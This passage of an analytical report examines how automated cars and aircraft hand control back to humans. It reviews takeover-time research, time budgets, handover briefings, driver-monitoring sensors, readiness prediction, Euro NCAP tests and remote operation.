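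TCAS follows fixed rules that engineers can inspect, which will be less true of advisers that use machine learning. EASA sorts such applications into three levels. At the first, the machine gives a person information or suggests decisions; at the second, person and machine work as a team; and at the third, the machine acts much more independently. An adviser would normally belong at the first level. However, the levels describe how authority is divided, and a pilot with full authority but 20 seconds to act may have very little chance to examine a suggestion.

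### Supervised driving

UN Regulation No. 171 sets rules for Level 2 systems, as No. 157 does for automated lane keeping. The driver remains responsible for driving throughout. The car must check that the driver is still engaged, using signs such as hands on the wheel and the direction of gaze, and warn a driver who is not. If the driver does not respond to escalating warnings, the car stops itself. So even an arrangement meant to avoid the takeover needs a fallback for drivers who have stopped supervising.

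The regulation distinguishes manoeuvres the driver starts, those the driver confirms and those the system starts by itself. Confirming a lane change is much like accepting advice, since nothing happens until the driver agrees. When the system starts the manoeuvre, the driver has to notice a bad decision and stop it. Suppose the car signals for three seconds before crossing the line. In that time the driver must check the mirror, judge the speed of a car coming up behind and intervene if necessary. A driver who is watching the road ahead would count as engaged but could still intervene too late.

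The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is the best-known failure of supervision. Uber paid a safety driver to watch the prototype car, but the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone during the trip. Uber's software detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, but did not classify her consistently or predict her path. Uber also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

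The NTSB faulted Uber as well as the driver. The company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras that filmed its drivers. One crash cannot establish how often supervisors stop watching, but it is consistent with Google's trial, in which some of the company's own employees also stopped watching the road.

Tesla's Autopilot provides evidence from ordinary owners. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. It concluded that the car's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. Tesla did not accept this analysis, but in December 2023 it issued a US recall and updated the software to add warnings and controls. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether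 the remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the update had continued to crash.

Tesla replies that Autopilot assists a driver who remains responsible, and that its cars crash less often per mile with the system on than off. The driver's responsibility bears more on who is to blame than on whether the arrangement is safe, since the Safety Critical Systems Club's objection to unreasonable demands applies whatever the driver has agreed to. The crash comparison is unfair because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

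Other manufacturers can argue that these cases are evidence against weak supervision of the driver, and that a car with a camera on the driver's eyes and a quick warning would have caught many of the lapses. That may well be true of a driver looking at a phone, but it is less clear for one who is looking at the road and has stopped thinking about it. This evidence doesn't apply to a stricter version of the view, in which the driver steers all the time and the machine only gives warnings and brakes in an emergency. Drivers then stay in practice but lose most of the convenience that sells Level 2 cars.

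To defend supervision, a manufacturer would have to show how often the system makes a mistake that could cause a crash, and how many of those mistakes drivers correct in time. Crash reports cover only the mistakes that drivers missed. The cars' records include the mistakes drivers caught, but only as moments when somebody braked or steered, mixed in with the many times a driver intervened for no particular reason.

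## How long a safe takeover takes

In an autopilot test, the pilot waits three seconds after recognising the fault, and TCAS allows five seconds for the response to a first advisory. A driver on the motorway gets at least ten seconds before the car may begin to stop. Designers and regulators chose these figures as allowances, and a safe takeover may take longer than any of them. Researchers have measured how long drivers take to resume control, mostly in simulators.

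*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review from Delft University of Technology, brings these measurements together from 100 articles published from 2010 to 2025, including six earlier reviews. It doesn't pool the results into new averages because Zhang and colleagues had already done that in a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies. Across the 520 takeover cases in that meta-analysis, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

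Some of that range may come from differences in when researchers stop timing. Some stop when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button to switch to manual driving. The Delft reviewers prefer to stop at the first conscious input, which experimenters usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. They argue that reaching for the controls is largely reflex and takes nearly the same time in different situations. But this stricter definition can still count a startled driver's reflex as a decision.

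### What slows a driver down

The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time. Some, such as traffic and weather, make the task harder, and others, such as fatigue, reduce what the driver can do. The factors interact, and laboratories combine them differently, so the size of each factor's effect is uncertain.

Traffic has one of the clearer effects on takeover time. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation changed the averages by less than 0.4 seconds, and older drivers were about as fast as younger ones. Li and colleagues did find an age difference, with older drivers taking 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, but their participants had been reading. The older drivers may have been slower there because a reader has to look up and refocus, while someone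 on the phone can keep looking at the road.

The form of the alert matters less. Yoon and colleagues tested light, sound and vibration, alone and in combination. For drivers on the phone, the mean takeover time was 2.56 seconds with a light alone and 2.11 seconds with a light and a sound. Adding vibration to the light and sound did not shorten it further. This supports the United Nations requirement for a light plus one other signal, but the difference of 0.45 seconds is less than half the standard deviation of about one second among drivers who received the same alert.

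Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time to do it. Many researchers use a time budget of seven seconds, which goes back to an experiment in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). Drivers in a moving simulator had five or seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h and were compared with people who had driven manually throughout. According to the Delft review, the mean takeover time was 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 with the longer one. Drivers therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before their first action and had the other 1.2 left after it. Gold and colleagues found that drivers with less time decided and reacted faster but generally performed worse.

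Drivers take over even more slowly when they are under no time pressure. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) cites an earlier review in which median takeover times were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on how engaged drivers were in another task. However, Huang and Pitts found that takeover time was almost the same whether drivers had four seconds or seven.

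A measured takeover time depends partly on how much time the drivers were given. If drivers respond in two seconds when they have five, a designer can't conclude that two seconds is enough. They may have skipped a mirror check that they would have made with ten seconds.

### Real cars

The review's evidence from real cars comes from Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, who studied 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The mean takeover time was 0.83 seconds at the fastest manufacturer and 3.10 seconds at the slowest. The reviewers calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis.

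Drivers may have been quicker in real cars because they were already watching the road. Companies normally pay the driver of a test car to do this, and a driver who is already watching skips several stages of the takeover. If so, these times are weak evidence of how quickly a Level 3 driver who is reading a book would take over. They also don't measure how well the drivers did after their first action.

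Simulators have the opposite problem. Participants may read or play a game, as Level 3 allows, but they know that nothing can hurt them and that a takeover request is coming. Clark (2020), in *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, notes that people behave in simulators much as they do on the road but perceive less risk. Neither kind of evidence covers an ordinary owner who is watching a film on a real motorway when the only takeover request in a month arrives.

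### The slow drivers

Averages also hide the drivers most at risk. Takeover times have a long tail, because nobody can respond in much less than half a second but some people take ten seconds or more. Eriksson and colleagues warn that a system designed for the average driver excludes a large share of drivers.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has a tail of this shape. For a lognormal distribution, the share of drivers who take longer than a time t is

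share slower than t = 1 − Φ( ln(t / median) / s )

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a median of 2.5 seconds and two values of s, all chosen for illustration:

| s | Mean | Over 5 seconds | Over 7 seconds | Over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 s | 8.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 3.2 s | 16.1% | 7.1% | 2.4% |

The median takeover time is 2.5 seconds in both rows, and the means differ by less than half a second. But in 100,000 requests, about 280 drivers would need more than ten seconds in the first row, compared with about 2,400 in the second. To match the first row's rate by making every driver proportionally faster, a designer would have to cut the second row's median to about 1.4 seconds, a far larger reduction than a better alert achieved in the experiment by Yoon and colleagues.

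The lower value of s is realistic for a single experiment. If the times in the three experiments were lognormal, their means and standard deviations would imply values of s between about 0.26 and 0.56. A fleet mixes tasks, roads and driver ages that each experiment kept apart, so its takeover times should vary more. Very long times could also be more common than the formula predicts, because drivers who have fallen asleep follow a different distribution from those who are awake.

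### Why a quick reaction can be a bad takeover

All these figures cover only the time up to the driver's first action. Researchers use several measures to judge the quality of what follows, and the most common is probably the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, and the minimum is its lowest value during the takeover. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wreck 194 metres away has a time to collision of seven seconds. If the driver, still at 100 km/h, steers out of the lane 56 metres from the wreck, the minimum is two seconds.

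If the driver first brakes to 60 km/h and then steers out at the same point, the minimum rises to 3.3 seconds. This is a better result, but Radlmayr and colleagues, whom the Delft reviewers cite, pointed out that drivers often achieve a longer minimum by braking abruptly, which makes the takeover uncomfortable.

Researchers therefore also record the hardest braking and the largest steering-wheel angle. They measure lateral deviation as how far the car strays from its place in the lane or how fast it moves sideways, which can reveal a driver who overcorrects. Eye trackers show when the driver first looks at the mirrors, how often and for how long. The reviewers count 38 indicators of how a takeover went and find no accepted standard among them, so a manufacturer has some freedom to choose those on which its system does well.

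*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether drivers who take over quickly also take over well. In a fixed simulator, 57 participants travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. While the car drove, they did a memory task at one of three difficulties, with no traffic, some traffic or more traffic. The car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to get past the crash. Each participant did this nine times, and 466 takeovers yielded usable data.

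The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict ten measures of the takeover from the driver's age, experience and style. They tested how much the model's error fell when they added either the driver's situation awareness or the driver's spare capacity, which is what the driver feels able to do minus what the task demands. Adding situation awareness cut the error by 9% for the time to press the button for manual control and by 10% for the first look at the road, but made no significant difference for steering, acceleration or braking. Adding spare capacity cut the error by 10% for steering, 14% for acceleration and 13% for braking, with no significant effect for the button press or the first look.

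Getting a driver to look up quickly and getting her to manoeuvre smoothly seem to be separate problems. With a better alert, a manufacturer could get faster reactions in every test without making drivers' manoeuvres any smoother.

The result needs some caution because participants rated their capacity after each takeover, and a driver who has just braked hard is likely to say that the task was demanding. Traffic could also explain part of the result. Drivers who looked at the side mirrors more often or for longer tended to steer and accelerate more sharply, but this may be because drivers in heavier traffic have more to look at and less room to move. A count of mirror glances is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was in the mirror. Drivers are also unreliable judges of their own takeovers, since those who checked the mirrors only briefly tended to be more satisfied with how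 they had done.

### How long the budget should be

The budget also has to cover what the driver does after the first action. The reviewers express it as

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

where the buffer is the time left after the first conscious input. They compare 11 experiments, whose authors recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, and calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65.

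That average depends on which time budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the 11 cases, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or longer. If drivers do better with seven seconds than with four, that shows four is too short, but not that seven is enough. Wan and Wu are an exception, since they tested budgets of up to a minute and judged ten seconds acceptable. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

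The same time budget also covers different distances at different speeds. In seven seconds, a vehicle travels 156 metres at 80 km/h and 253 metres at 130 km/h. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h and suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

The main argument against very long time budgets is that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The reviewers draw an upside-down U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then worsen. The improvement is well supported, but the decline mostly concerns comfort and efficiency, and the reviewers call the curve qualitative and want experiments to test it. For safety, a curve that levels off fits the evidence at least as well as one that turns down.

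In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tried to find the point beyond which extra time helps little. They appear to have used the same experiment with 57 drivers and a seven-second budget. Nobody crashed. Drivers with a buffer of five or six seconds felt almost no risk, were the most satisfied, and steered and braked more gently than drivers with short buffers. Six seconds was hardly better than five. When drivers needed less than a second to finish their evasive manoeuvre, their control was often rushed.

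But everybody had the same seven seconds, so only drivers who responded within two seconds had a buffer of five or six. Those drivers may also have been more alert or skilful, or had an empty road. The experiment can't show that a slower driver would have done as well with more time. Nor can it show what happens with buffers longer than seven seconds, since nobody could have one.

Still, suppose drivers need about five seconds after their first action. With a ten-second time budget, they must then act within five seconds, and in the illustration above between 8% and 16% would not. Most of them would probably avoid a crash, but they would have less time than the experiment suggests is comfortable. If the manoeuvre needed only one second, 0.5% to 3.4% would have too little time. How much time people need after the first action therefore matters as much as how fast they react, and researchers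 know less about it.

Participants also reported how much more time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and slower drivers wanted more than faster ones. The researchers fitted a line to the preferred budgets:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over would prefer a total of about 8.3 seconds, and one who needs five would prefer about 10.4. A rule based on such preferences sets the time budget for a car that could predict the driver's takeover time. The car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule's budgets were on average 13% closer to what drivers wanted than a fixed seven seconds.

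This is a modest gain over a weak baseline. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine would probably also have come closer to what they wanted, but Liang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, while 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. No participant experienced an adaptive budget.

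An adaptive budget is also possible only when the car has time to spare, as it does before a motorway exit on its route. When its sensors have just detected an obstacle, the car can usefully adapt only its speed for a slow driver.

### What the request should tell the driver

With the same amount of time available, a driver can take over sooner if the request helps her understand the situation. The United Nations regulation requires a picture of hands on a steering wheel, which shows her what to do with her hands but not why she needs to take over or whether there is a vehicle in the next lane.

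Shift workers have long had to brief a colleague before handing over a task that cannot stop. Clark reviewed 83 sources on these handovers from hospitals, air traffic control, power generation and other high-risk work, and found 19 techniques. The most common was a standard format, which appeared in 54 sources, followed by speaking aloud (38) and reviewing what happened earlier (35). These counts reflect what practitioners and researchers favour, and some of the rarer techniques have hardly any supporting evidence.

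Omitting one item from a handover can lead to an accident. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, one shift had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the next shift started the pump without knowing this. Explosions followed shortly afterwards. British air traffic controllers use the mnemonic PRAWNS to make sure they cover air pressure, runways, weather and other fixed items. Hospitals find fixed lists harder to use because patients vary more, and a rigid list can fill the time with irrelevant details.

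Two other handover practices from aviation would suit cars well. In some cockpits, one pilot says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control", so that both know who is flying. In air traffic control, the incoming controller listens in and studies the radar before taking over, and the outgoing one stays for a while afterwards to watch. A car could likewise keep looking for hazards after the driver takes the wheel and warn her about any she seems to have missed.

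Clark tested some of these ideas on 40 drivers, who sat in pairs in a simulator with two steering wheels and passed control back and forth. One driver in each pair played the automation. In two conditions, that driver worked through a checklist covering hazards, lane, fuel, speed, the next exit and the action to take. The incoming driver repeated each item in one of these conditions and answered questions about it in the other. In a third condition, the incoming driver asked whatever seemed useful. The fourth had only a 60-second countdown, modelled on a design by Volvo.

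Before and after these conditions, the pairs could pass control however they liked. Before, 85% of the exchanges were only a notice and a confirmation, with no information about the road. Afterwards, 30% were, and drivers passed on an average of 1.6 kinds of information each time, up from 0.39. They often asked questions, frequently mixing these with other methods, but never chose to repeat items back. When drivers asked their own questions, they asked about immediate threats, speed and what was coming up.

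So people who have experienced a more informative exchange seem to want one, although some of the increase may come from participants doing what the experiment had just taught them. It is less clear whether it made them safer, because the method had a barely significant effect on how much the car moved sideways in the first five seconds. The drivers also exchanged control about once a minute, so nobody had been away from the task for long. A briefing may help somebody who has been reading for an hour more.

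A spoken briefing also takes time. At about 150 words a minute, a voice can fit about 25 words into ten seconds, and the driver has to act during those seconds too. The full checklist with questions and answers suits a planned exit a few minutes away, but an urgent takeover leaves time for little more than the hazard and the action, such as "lane closed, move left". A voice can help by directing the driver's eyes to the danger while they are still finding the road. But if the car requests a takeover because its cameras have failed, it may not be able to detect whether the left lane is clear, and it would be safer to announce only the camera failure.

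Designers can gain time for a fuller briefing by splitting the request into two stages, with a first signal to prepare and a second to act. A driver who puts her book away and looks around after the first signal has already begun to understand the situation when the second one comes, so the time allowed after it has to cover only the remaining steps. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS uses its traffic advisory as the first stage.

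According to Liang and colleagues, J. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that drivers preferred an interval of seven seconds between the signals, which gave them enough awareness of the situation and good performance. With nine seconds, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. At 130 km/h, a car would travel about 500 metres during seven seconds of preparation and another seven to act. It can give that much warning of roadworks on its map, but not of an obstacle that its sensors first detect at 150 metres.

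## Whether readiness can be measured before the takeover

A car can give a slow driver more time only if it can predict that she will be slow before it issues the takeover request. It has to make this prediction from cabin sensors while she is doing something else. Engineers call this driver monitoring, a term that covers three separate questions: whether the driver is in the seat and awake, whether she is attending to the road, and whether she could take over well at that moment, in that traffic.

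A driver can be awake without paying attention, and attention alone doesn't determine how well they will take over. A driver absorbed in a film might still take over well on an empty road with plenty of warning, while a new driver who is watching the road closely might handle a sudden lane closure badly. No sensor measures readiness directly, and UN Regulation No. 157 mostly requires the car to check that the driver is available until they respond to a takeover request.

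### What each sensor picks up

A seat sensor and a belt switch show that somebody is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, but not whether that person is awake.

A car can sense hands on the wheel from the small turning force they exert. Early Level 2 systems relied on this to keep drivers attentive, but some drivers got around the check and drove hands-free, as Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) report in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for a UK government agency. Many cars also monitor the driver's steering for signs of fatigue, but this is little use at Level 3, where the car steers.

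Manufacturers have therefore moved towards cameras. A camera pointed at the face can measure how far the eyelids are open and how long they stay shut. A long closure is good evidence of sleep, but that evidence comes late, since a car at 130 km/h travels 108 metres in three seconds. Some people's eyes are also naturally narrower than others', so a monitor with a threshold set for wide eyes could wrongly classify alert drivers as sleepy. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the European programme that rates new cars for safety, requires monitors to work for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres.

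The same camera can estimate where the driver is looking. Euro NCAP distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns her head, from "lizard" movements, in which she moves mainly her eyes. A monitor that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward while reading a phone held against the wheel. Very dark sunglasses can hide the eyes from the camera. Euro NCAP's protocol allows the monitor to stop working in that case, provided the car alerts the driver.

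A camera with a wider view shows posture, such as whether the driver is leaning over or holding a cup. This helps to predict how long she will need to reach the controls, but is little help in predicting whether she will know what to do with them. Heart rate reflects stress, effort and fatigue, and can change while the driver's behaviour looks the same. It doesn't show the cause of the change, since a tense film may affect heart rate in the same way as a tense junction.

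None of these sensors reliably detects a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. This may be common among people who only have to watch. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that link supervising a partly automated car to mind wandering and declining vigilance. Gaze is still useful, because other studies in the review found that attention to the relevant parts of the road is associated with better situation awareness. But an association across many drivers doesn't establish that a monitor can use gaze to tell whether a particular driver is aware of the situation.

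### Asking the driver

A car could also ask drivers whether they are ready. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, considers cars that talk with the driver before a takeover. The paper reports no experiment but gives a useful example. A car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and he glances up and says, "I'm ready." His reply could mean that he has understood the scene or only that he is doing as he was told.

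Feng distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding what is happening there, intending to step in and being able to handle the car, and notes that some of these take longer to develop than others. Prompting the driver also changes the behaviour being measured. A driver who looks at a blocked lane without a prompt has probably noticed the blockage, but one who looks because the car prompted him may not have. Asking the driver a question, such as which lane is open, would give better evidence of understanding, but it would also take attention and time that the driver may need for the manoeuvre.

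### How to build a readiness predictor

Developers usually train a computer model to combine the sensor readings into one readiness score. They train it on recordings of drivers, each labeled with how ready the driver was, and adjust the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. They then test it on recordings that were not used in training, preferably of new drivers, because a model can learn the habits of particular drivers and fail on everyone else.

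The hardest part of measuring readiness is labeling how ready a driver was. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* (2024) describes setting a clear and objective standard for readiness as a complex problem. Researchers have mainly based their labels on either observers' opinions or the quality of later takeovers.

Camera-based scoring of driver readiness on real roads began with the "Observable Readiness Index", which Deo and Trivedi based on observers' ratings in *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018). They filmed 11 people in a Tesla Model S that was steering itself on Californian motorways, and cut the recordings into 260 clips of 30 seconds. Five raters who knew the Tesla system scored the driver's readiness from 1 to 5 for every two seconds of video. All five scored 20 of the clips,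 and two of them scored each of the rest.

The raters agreed more about when readiness rose and fell than about its level. One rarely gave more than 3, while another gave mostly 3 to 5. Deo and Trivedi corrected for this by matching each rater's scores to the same percentile of the pooled scores. They then measured agreement as

agreement = variation between clips / (variation between clips + variation between raters + random error)

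which would be 1 if the raters always gave identical scores. For the clips that all five had scored, the correction raised agreement between single raters from 0.42 to 0.58. The average of the five was more reliable, at 0.87, because individual errors partly cancel out. The average of two raters, which supplied most of the labels, reached 0.77.

The model used the driver's gaze, hands, posture and the distance of the feet from the pedals, measured 30 times a second. It estimated the index from the previous two seconds of data and learned to give more weight to informative moments, such as a quick look at a phone. On the test clips, its scores differed from the raters' by 0.45 points on average. The error was 0.58 with gaze alone, 0.57 with hands alone and 0.46 with both, so posture and feet added almost nothing. Errors from gaze and hands can offset each other. When a driver drank from a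 bottle with his eyes on the road, the gaze-only model scored him too high and the hands-only model scored him too low.

With an error of 0.45 points, the model imitated the raters quite well, but the raters may have been wrong. They saw the driver's body and feet but had no separate view of the road, so they could hardly take traffic into account. They may have shared a mistaken idea of what an unready driver looks like, and averaging their scores would not remove that error. Nobody checked the scores against takeovers. The test was also smaller than its roughly 50,000 samples suggest, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The samples came from six drivers, three of whom were new to the model, and Deo and Trivedi report a single error figure for all six.

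In *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data*, Braunagel and colleagues instead labelled drivers as ready or unready by how well they took over. Their system predicted readiness from gaze, the driver's other activity and the complexity of the traffic, and it was correct 79% of the time with 81 people in a simulator. These labels are closer to what a monitoring system has to predict, but they are harder to collect in large numbers. Each takeover produces one label for one hazard, while two hours of Deo and Trivedi's video produced 3,900 scored segments. The 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how many takeovers went well. If 79% of them did, a system that called every driver ready would be just as accurate.

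### Whether the driver or the situation matters more

Braunagel and colleagues included the traffic because the same driver may be ready for one hazard and not for another. Azimi and colleagues tested how much the hazard matters compared with what the driver has been doing. They put 38 drivers, with an average age of 28, in a simulator that drove itself until a voice asked them to take control. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a stationary vehicle blocking the left lane. Beforehand, the driver had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory task, comparing each item heard with the one two places earlier. Every participant faced all six combinations.

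A wristband recorded heartbeats and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal. A forehead sensor used light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. After each takeover, participants rated how demanding it had been.

The type of hazard affected drivers' responses far more than the other task did. With no other task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds from their first control input to clear the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to clear the blocked lane. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 m/s² for the blocked lane. The pedestrian manoeuvre was 0.4 seconds shorter with conversation and 0.1 seconds longer with the memory task, but neither difference was statistically significant.

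Azimi and colleagues conclude that the hazard is the main influence on how people take over. This agrees with the experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which heavy traffic slowed drivers more than a phone conversation did. But the result is weaker evidence that the driver's state hardly matters. Timing began at the first control input, so it excluded the preceding delay, when a distracted driver would be expected to lose time. Both tasks also let drivers keep their eyes on the road, unlike reading a book. And the margins of error are wide enough that either task could have changed the manoeuvre's duration by two seconds or more.

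The difference between the hazards should also be interpreted cautiously. Timing ended when the driver stopped, changed lanes or got past the hazard, and stopping for a pedestrian can take longer than steering around a wreck, even when drivers are equally ready. Participants also met the pedestrian earlier in the session, so they had more practice by the time they reached the blocked lane.

Unexpectedly, drivers rated takeovers after the memory task as less demanding than those after no task, and their skin showed fewer bursts of arousal. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching a car drive itself may be a strain, or that participants neglected the tasks and watched the road. The skin readings may differ only because the periods without a task were longer, since the number of bursts per minute did not differ significantly. Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, showed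 no significant overall difference.

They propose that future cars might give drivers a light, structured task to keep them in a steadier state. The experiment gives little support for this, since neither task made takeovers significantly faster. It also compared averages between conditions and didn't use a driver's signals to predict how that driver would take over, so it can't show whether a wristband would improve a readiness score. It does give developers a reason to include the road in the score, at least for hazards the car can identify in advance, such as roadworks on its map.

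### What 10,000 checks would find

Even an accurate monitor will raise many false alarms if drivers are rarely unready. As an invented example, suppose that a car makes 10,000 checks and the driver is unready in 100 of them. If the monitor detects 90% of the unready cases and wrongly flags 5% of the ready ones, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
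|---|---|---|---|
| Driver unready | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Driver ready | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. The monitor is 95% accurate overall, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of ready drivers.

A driver who gets five false alarms for every true one will probably start to ignore the alarms or look for a way to switch the monitor off. The true alarms then lose much of their value, even though the monitor detects as well as before. If the car responds to an alarm by issuing a takeover request, each false alarm also causes an unnecessary takeover, which carries some risk.

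Individually, the ten misses are more dangerous because the car still relies on a driver who is not ready. This causes no harm unless a takeover is needed before she recovers. In that case, the automatic stop protects her only if she doesn't respond.

A designer can reduce false alarms by waiting for two flags in a row. If the errors were independent, the monitor would then raise a false alarm for about 25 ready drivers instead of 495, and still catch 81 of the 100 unready ones. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a driver whose sunglasses confuse the camera at one check will still be wearing them at the next. Waiting also delays the alarm for a driver who has fallen asleep.

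Matching the response to the strength of the monitor's evidence may work better. Euro NCAP awards points to cars whose collision warning or automatic braking acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted or impaired. A ready driver will hardly notice if the car does this by mistake. A Level 3 car could similarly slow down a little or allow a longer time budget when there is weak evidence that the driver is not ready, and save the alarm for stronger evidence.

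### What the current tests cover

Euro NCAP now gives driver monitoring much more weight in its ratings. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two points before 2026, while monitoring is now worth 25. Fifteen of these are for distraction, including phone use, and the other ten are for drowsiness, sleep, unresponsiveness and other impairment such as drunkenness.

The protocol defines most of these states by durations that a camera can measure. A long distraction is a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds. Short distractions count once they add up to ten seconds within half a minute, although manufacturers may propose another method. Closing the eyes for one to two seconds counts as a microsleep, and closing them for three seconds or more counts as sleep. A driver counts as unresponsive if she keeps her eyes closed for six seconds or doesn't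 look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) describes how laboratories check a sample of the manufacturer's claims. To test for distraction, a test driver looks ahead for four seconds and then at an assigned place, such as the passenger footwell, until the car warns him. To test for sleep, he closes his eyes for up to seven seconds. To test for unresponsiveness, he keeps them closed for at least 13 seconds, until the car has finished its emergency manoeuvre. He wears an accessory chosen at random, such as a cap or face mask.

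The laboratory also drives each car on public roads and notes irrelevant warnings, such as a distraction alert while the driver is looking ahead. Euro NCAP may withhold the points for a feature that causes serious driver acceptance problems. This at least discourages manufacturers from passing the staged tests with a monitor that constantly gives warnings.

Before the tests, the manufacturer submits its own evidence. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests detecting 80% of long distractions away from the driving task, but only 40% of sleep episodes, with one false sleep alert every 200 hours. These figures are indicative, not pass marks. Suppose drivers fall asleep once every 1,000 hours, another invented figure. Over 10,000 hours, a monitor that matched the guidance would detect four of the ten sleep episodes and raise 50 false alerts.

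The guidance suggests measuring false alerts over 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving, which is too short to measure the rarest ones reliably. The suggested rate of false alerts for an unresponsive driver is one in 1,000 hours. If a monitor raised none in 200 hours, its true rate could still be up to about 15 times the suggested rate, at 95% confidence.

A more basic objection is that these tests measure whether a monitor detects staged behaviour, not whether a driver is ready to take over. A test driver who closes his eyes on cue is awake, and may sit differently from someone who has dozed off. More importantly, the tests don't include a takeover from an automated system, so they don't measure how well he performs one. A monitor could detect every staged glance and still give no useful warning about a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

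Euro NCAP's use of staged glances is reasonable, because a laboratory can't ask people to fall asleep at 80 km/h and staging allows every car to be tested in the same way. A monitor that misses closed eyes is also unlikely to detect anything subtler. However, the tests were not designed for Level 3. According to Deans and colleagues, both Euro NCAP's protocols and the European Union's rules focus on safe driving in conventional cars. A four-second look at a screen is a distraction for someone who is driving, but a Level 3 driver may watch a whole film. The relevant tests for a Level 3 driver are those of sleep and unresponsiveness, which concern availability.

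Deans and colleagues found no industry standard for testing and validating driver monitors in real-world use. A manufacturer that claims to measure readiness could provide better evidence by issuing takeover requests both to drivers its monitor rates as ready and to drivers it rates as unready, then comparing how they perform. Feng proposes that such evaluations also separately measure what drivers understood and report how often the monitor wrongly rates a driver as ready. If the car talks to its driver, Feng would test the predictor on new kinds of prompts as well as new drivers.

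## What an operator loses by not being on board

A remote operator helps a vehicle, or takes it over, from a desk that may be in another country. The operator either steers and brakes (remote driving) or gives information or approval while the vehicle drives itself (remote assistance). An employer can check a remote operator's availability more easily than a carmaker can check a driver's, because the operator works in a supervised room and a manager can send home anyone who is tired. Readiness is harder to ensure, because the operator knows only what the vehicle's sensors detect and the link transmits.

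In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies how they use remote staff. His office published the replies together. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, a driverless-truck company, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's reply describes shifts of less than eight hours, with ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes of work. Shorter shifts should help operators stay alert, but remote operators still lack the sensory information they would have in the vehicle.

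### What each sense was for

Someone on board feels hard braking, a skid or a burst tyre through the seat and the steering wheel, often before looking at any instrument. Accelerometers can measure the same movements, and the control station can then display them, sound an alarm, shake the operator's seat or apply force to the steering wheel. Physical feedback works even when the operator is looking at the wrong screen, but it has to arrive promptly, because an operator who feels a skid half a second late may steer to correct it after it has ended.

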